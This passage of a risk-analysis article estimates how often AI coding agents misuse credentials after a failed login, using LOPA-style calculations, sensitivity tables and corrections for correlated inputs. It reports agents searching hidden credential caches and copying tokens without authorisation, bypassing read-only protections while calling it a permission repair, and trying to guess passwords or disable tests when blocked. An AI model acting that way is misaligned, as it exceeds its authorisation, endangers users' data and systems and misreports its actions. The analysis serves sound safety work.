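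OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from real work in which an agent went further. The user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running on a remote machine, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. The model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find or move credentials.

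The card does not report how often this happens. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a user would strongly object to, but called the absolute rates low. The case shows that a failed login can lead an agent to search for other credentials, but it can't provide a number for the calculation. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI also says that agents used third parties' publicly exposed credentials in the attack.

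### The estimate for a laptop

The calculation has the same form as in LOPA, with a failed credential as the initiating event:

**unauthorised uses a year = sessions a year × share that meet a failed credential × reach × use given reach**

If agents run 1,000 sessions a year and encounter a failed credential in 1% of them, there are ten initiating events a year. If the probability that an agent can reach a production credential is 0.4, and the probability that it then uses it is 0.01, the estimate is 10 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04 unauthorised uses a year, or one every 25 years. If the probability of use is 0.06, the estimate is 0.24 a year, or about one every four years.

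| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions a year | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Share that meet a failed credential | 1% | Assumed |
| Reach | 0.4 | Assumed, within the 5% to 85% range for developer machines |
| Use given reach | 0.01 to 0.06 | Measured in simulated continuations of real sessions |

If the analyst enters 1 for reach, the estimate is 0.1 to 0.6 a year. A measured reach of 0.4 would lower it by a factor of only 2.5. Under the rounding rule of Bridges and colleagues, 0.4 would count as 1, so the estimate would not change.

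A developer who starts four or five sessions a day runs about a thousand in a year of 230 working days. A company with 100 such developers would multiply every result by 100, so at a reach of 0.4 it would expect 4 to 24 unauthorised uses a year.

Most of those uses might do no lasting harm. In the database study, 22 of the 24 uses changed something, but only two permanently destroyed data. If the same fraction, one in 12, applied here, the laptop estimate would be 0.003 to 0.02 permanent data losses per developer per year. Because the fraction is based on only two cases of permanent loss, its 95% range is wide, from about 2% to 26%. The fraction would also differ for another kind of credential.

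The estimate also covers only one cause of accidents. It excludes cases where an agent deletes the wrong database with a credential it was supposed to use, and cases where an agent follows an attacker's instructions. Estimating each of those would require its own initiating event and measured rate.

### A keyless CI job and a brokered container

The same ten failures a year lead to different results in other environments. In a keyless CI job that deploys to production, reach is close to 100% for live credentials of any kind. If the workflow passes in no stored secrets, reach for long-lived credentials is 0.4% to 15%, the range for credentials left in the repository.

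An agent in a container with a credential broker may find the same leftover credentials. If the broker's policy allows the harmful request, reach is 1. Otherwise, only the leftover credentials count towards reach.

| Environment | Reach | Basis for reach | Unauthorised uses a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop | 0.4 | Assumed | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Keyless deployment job, long-lived credentials | 0.004 to 0.15 | Estimated from partly measured inputs | 0.0004 to 0.09 |
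| Keyless deployment job, any live credential | 1 | Follows from the job's design | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Brokered container, policy refuses the act | 0.004 to 0.15 | Estimated from partly measured inputs | 0.0004 to 0.09 |
| Brokered container, policy allows the act | 1 | Follows from the policy | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The number of sessions and the share with a failed credential are assumptions in every row. The use figure was measured only for a colleague's GitHub credential, so applying it to CI jobs and brokers is another assumption.

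That assumption is least safe for the keyless job. An agent may avoid acting under a colleague's name but treat the job's cloud identity as its own. Lim and Neo also tested the three models on a file marked read-only, and the models bypassed the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Some models' output described this as repairing a permission. If agents used a job's cloud identity as readily, with use at 0.9, the keyless job would have nine unauthorised uses a year instead of 0.1 to 0.6.

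An explicit rule reduced this behaviour. When the project's rules forbade changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 sessions. An owner who relies on such a rule should test it with the model their agents will use.

### Which input moves the result most

Varying one input at a time shows where better data would help. This table starts from ten failures a year, a reach of 0.4 and a use of 0.025, about midway between 0.01 and 0.06 on a logarithmic scale. These inputs give 0.1 unauthorised uses a year.

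| Input varied | From | To | Uses a year | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sessions that meet a failed credential | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 to 1 | 100 |
| Use given reach, including the highest rate in Dhuri's test | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.04 to 2.7 | 67 |
| Reach of a long-lived credential on a laptop | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 0.21 | 17 |
| Use given reach, within the range from Lim and Neo | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.24 | 6 |

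The estimate depends most on the share of sessions in which an agent encounters a failed credential. None of the studies measured this share in ordinary work, so its range, a factor of ten in either direction, is a guess. It is also probably the easiest input for a company to measure, because agents' logs record rejected requests. A few weeks of logs from a busy team would be enough to replace the guess with a count.

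Use given reach comes next if the analyst doesn't know which agent a team runs. The 0.67 comes from OpenCode's ten attempts in 15 runs, including the one that the filter blocked. This range should narrow considerably once the analyst knows the agent and has tested it on a failed credential.

Reach contributes less to the uncertainty than either of these, but an owner can change it more reliably. Moving an agent from a laptop with a reach of 0.4 to a container with a reach of 0.004 lowers the result a hundredfold, whichever model the agent runs on. If the container's reach is 0.15 instead, the reduction is less than threefold, so the benefit also depends on clearing credentials out of the repository.

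### When a failed credential also changes the other inputs

Multiplying the inputs is valid only if the probability that an event becomes an accident does not depend on how many events occur. Tantawy and colleagues show why in deriving the rule behind LOPA. If *k* initiating events happen in a year and each has the same probability *p* of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is *kp*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* then gives *p* times the expected number of events. The events do not have to follow any particular pattern in time.

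A failed credential can break that condition because the failure may prompt the agent to search for another one. In the database study, 23 of the 24 uses followed a refusal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a similar pattern when they gave eight models software repairs that the environment made impossible. In some runs, the agent made an unsafe request, such as one to guess a password, read a protected credential or disable a test. In the runs that needed outside help, all of these requests came after the agent had seen enough to know it was blocked.

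The analyst therefore needs the rate of use after a failure. Kaya and colleagues' 0.6% is an average over all their tasks, including many that the restricted account could complete, but the rate was 6% in the task that produced most of the uses. Multiplying ten failures a year by 0.6% instead of 6% would make the estimate ten times too low.

Giving the agent another way to respond to a failure can also change the rate. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a person for help, the share of blocked runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after being blocked fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. These rates include unsafe requests that don't involve credentials, so they don't estimate credential use. The reduction also depends on the model using the tool, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still had an unsafe request.

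Reach may also be higher or lower than usual at the moment of failure, depending on the cause. If a developer's only sign-in has expired, every tool that relies on it stops working, and the agent can reach less than usual. If one key in a folder of 50 has expired, the other 49 may still work. Measuring reach at random times would overstate the risk in the first case and could understate it in the second.

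Stricter environments may cause more failures. In *Permission Denied* (2026), agents working under a hardened security policy had at least one action blocked in 675 of 2,051 trials. The control had no restrictions, so no actions were blocked. Most of the blocks concerned network access, but in 283 trials (14%) an action was refused because the agent lacked privileges.

If moving to a brokered container raised the share of sessions with a failed credential from 1% to 14%, initiating events would rise from 10 to 140 a year. The high estimate for the container would rise from 0.09 to about 1.3 unauthorised uses a year, above the laptop's 0.24. The real increase is probably smaller, because a refusal for lack of privileges is not always a failed credential, and a company can set up its container to suit the work. An analyst who lowers the estimate of reach for a new environment should also count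 credential failures there.

### Careless teams and average teams

A team that leaves production credentials where agents can reach them may also neglect its backups. When the same teams do both, multiplying company-wide averages underestimates the risk. Suppose a company has two teams of equal size. Each team's agents encounter five failed credentials a year, and the safeguard is a backup that may fail.

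| | Careful team | Careless team | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed credentials a year | 5 | 5 | 10 in total |
| Reach | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.4 on average |
| Use given reach | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 on average |
| Chance that the backup fails | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.2 on average |
| Uses without a working backup, a year | 0.0003 | 0.0855 | 0.086 in total |

Multiplying the averages gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.048 a year. The true figure is 0.086, almost twice as high, and nearly all of it comes from the careless team. If that team also had nine of the ten failures, the averages would still give 0.048, but the true figure would be 0.154, more than three times as high.

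For two inputs, the gap has a simple form. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

**average of (events × reach) = average events × average reach + covariance of events and reach**

Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance between failures and reach, so the product is too low when teams with more failures also have more reach. If teams with strict controls have more failures and less reach, the covariance is negative and the product is too high.

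Reach cannot exceed 1, so entering 1 limits this error. In the example, the estimate becomes 10 × 1 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is above the true 0.086. The estimate can still be too low if the other inputs are linked. If the careless team has nine of the ten failures, the true value rises to 0.154, because failures and weak backups now occur together.

A company can avoid the problem by calculating each team's risk separately and adding the results. This requires more data, but mostly from the teams with the highest risk. In the example, the careful team's risk is so small that a tenfold error in any of its inputs would barely change the total.

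### Counting the same protection twice

Narrow permissions are easy to count twice, once in reach and once in use. Suppose 40% of machines hold a live production credential, but on half of those machines no credential permits deletion. The reach for deletions is then 0.2. With ten failures a year and a use of 0.06, the estimate is 10 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.12 deletions a year.

Least-privilege permissions should count only once in the estimate. An analyst can enter reach as 0.4 and count permissions as a safeguard that fails half the time, or enter reach as 0.2, which already excludes the machines where permissions prevent deletion. Both give 0.12. Entering 0.2 and also counting permissions as a safeguard would wrongly halve the result to 0.06. On the remaining machines, the agent holds a credential that permits deletion, so the safeguard fails every time.

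The same mistake can happen with the agent's search. The database study's 0.6% already includes the many trials in which the agent never saw the login, so multiplying it by the 2.6% chance of seeing the login would make the result almost 40 times too low. The 2.6% should be multiplied by the 23% chance that the agent uses the login once it has seen it, which gives 0.6% again.

If a company measures use with its rules file and help tool in place, the measured rate already includes their effect, so crediting them again as safeguards would count that effect twice. Primatech also warns against combining several modest factors to claim a tenfold reduction, because dependencies between them can make the estimated risk too low. Factors of 0.5 for permissions, 0.4 for reach and 0.5 for a rules file multiply to 0.1, but if the same well-run teams account for all three, there may be almost no reduction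 in the rest of the company.
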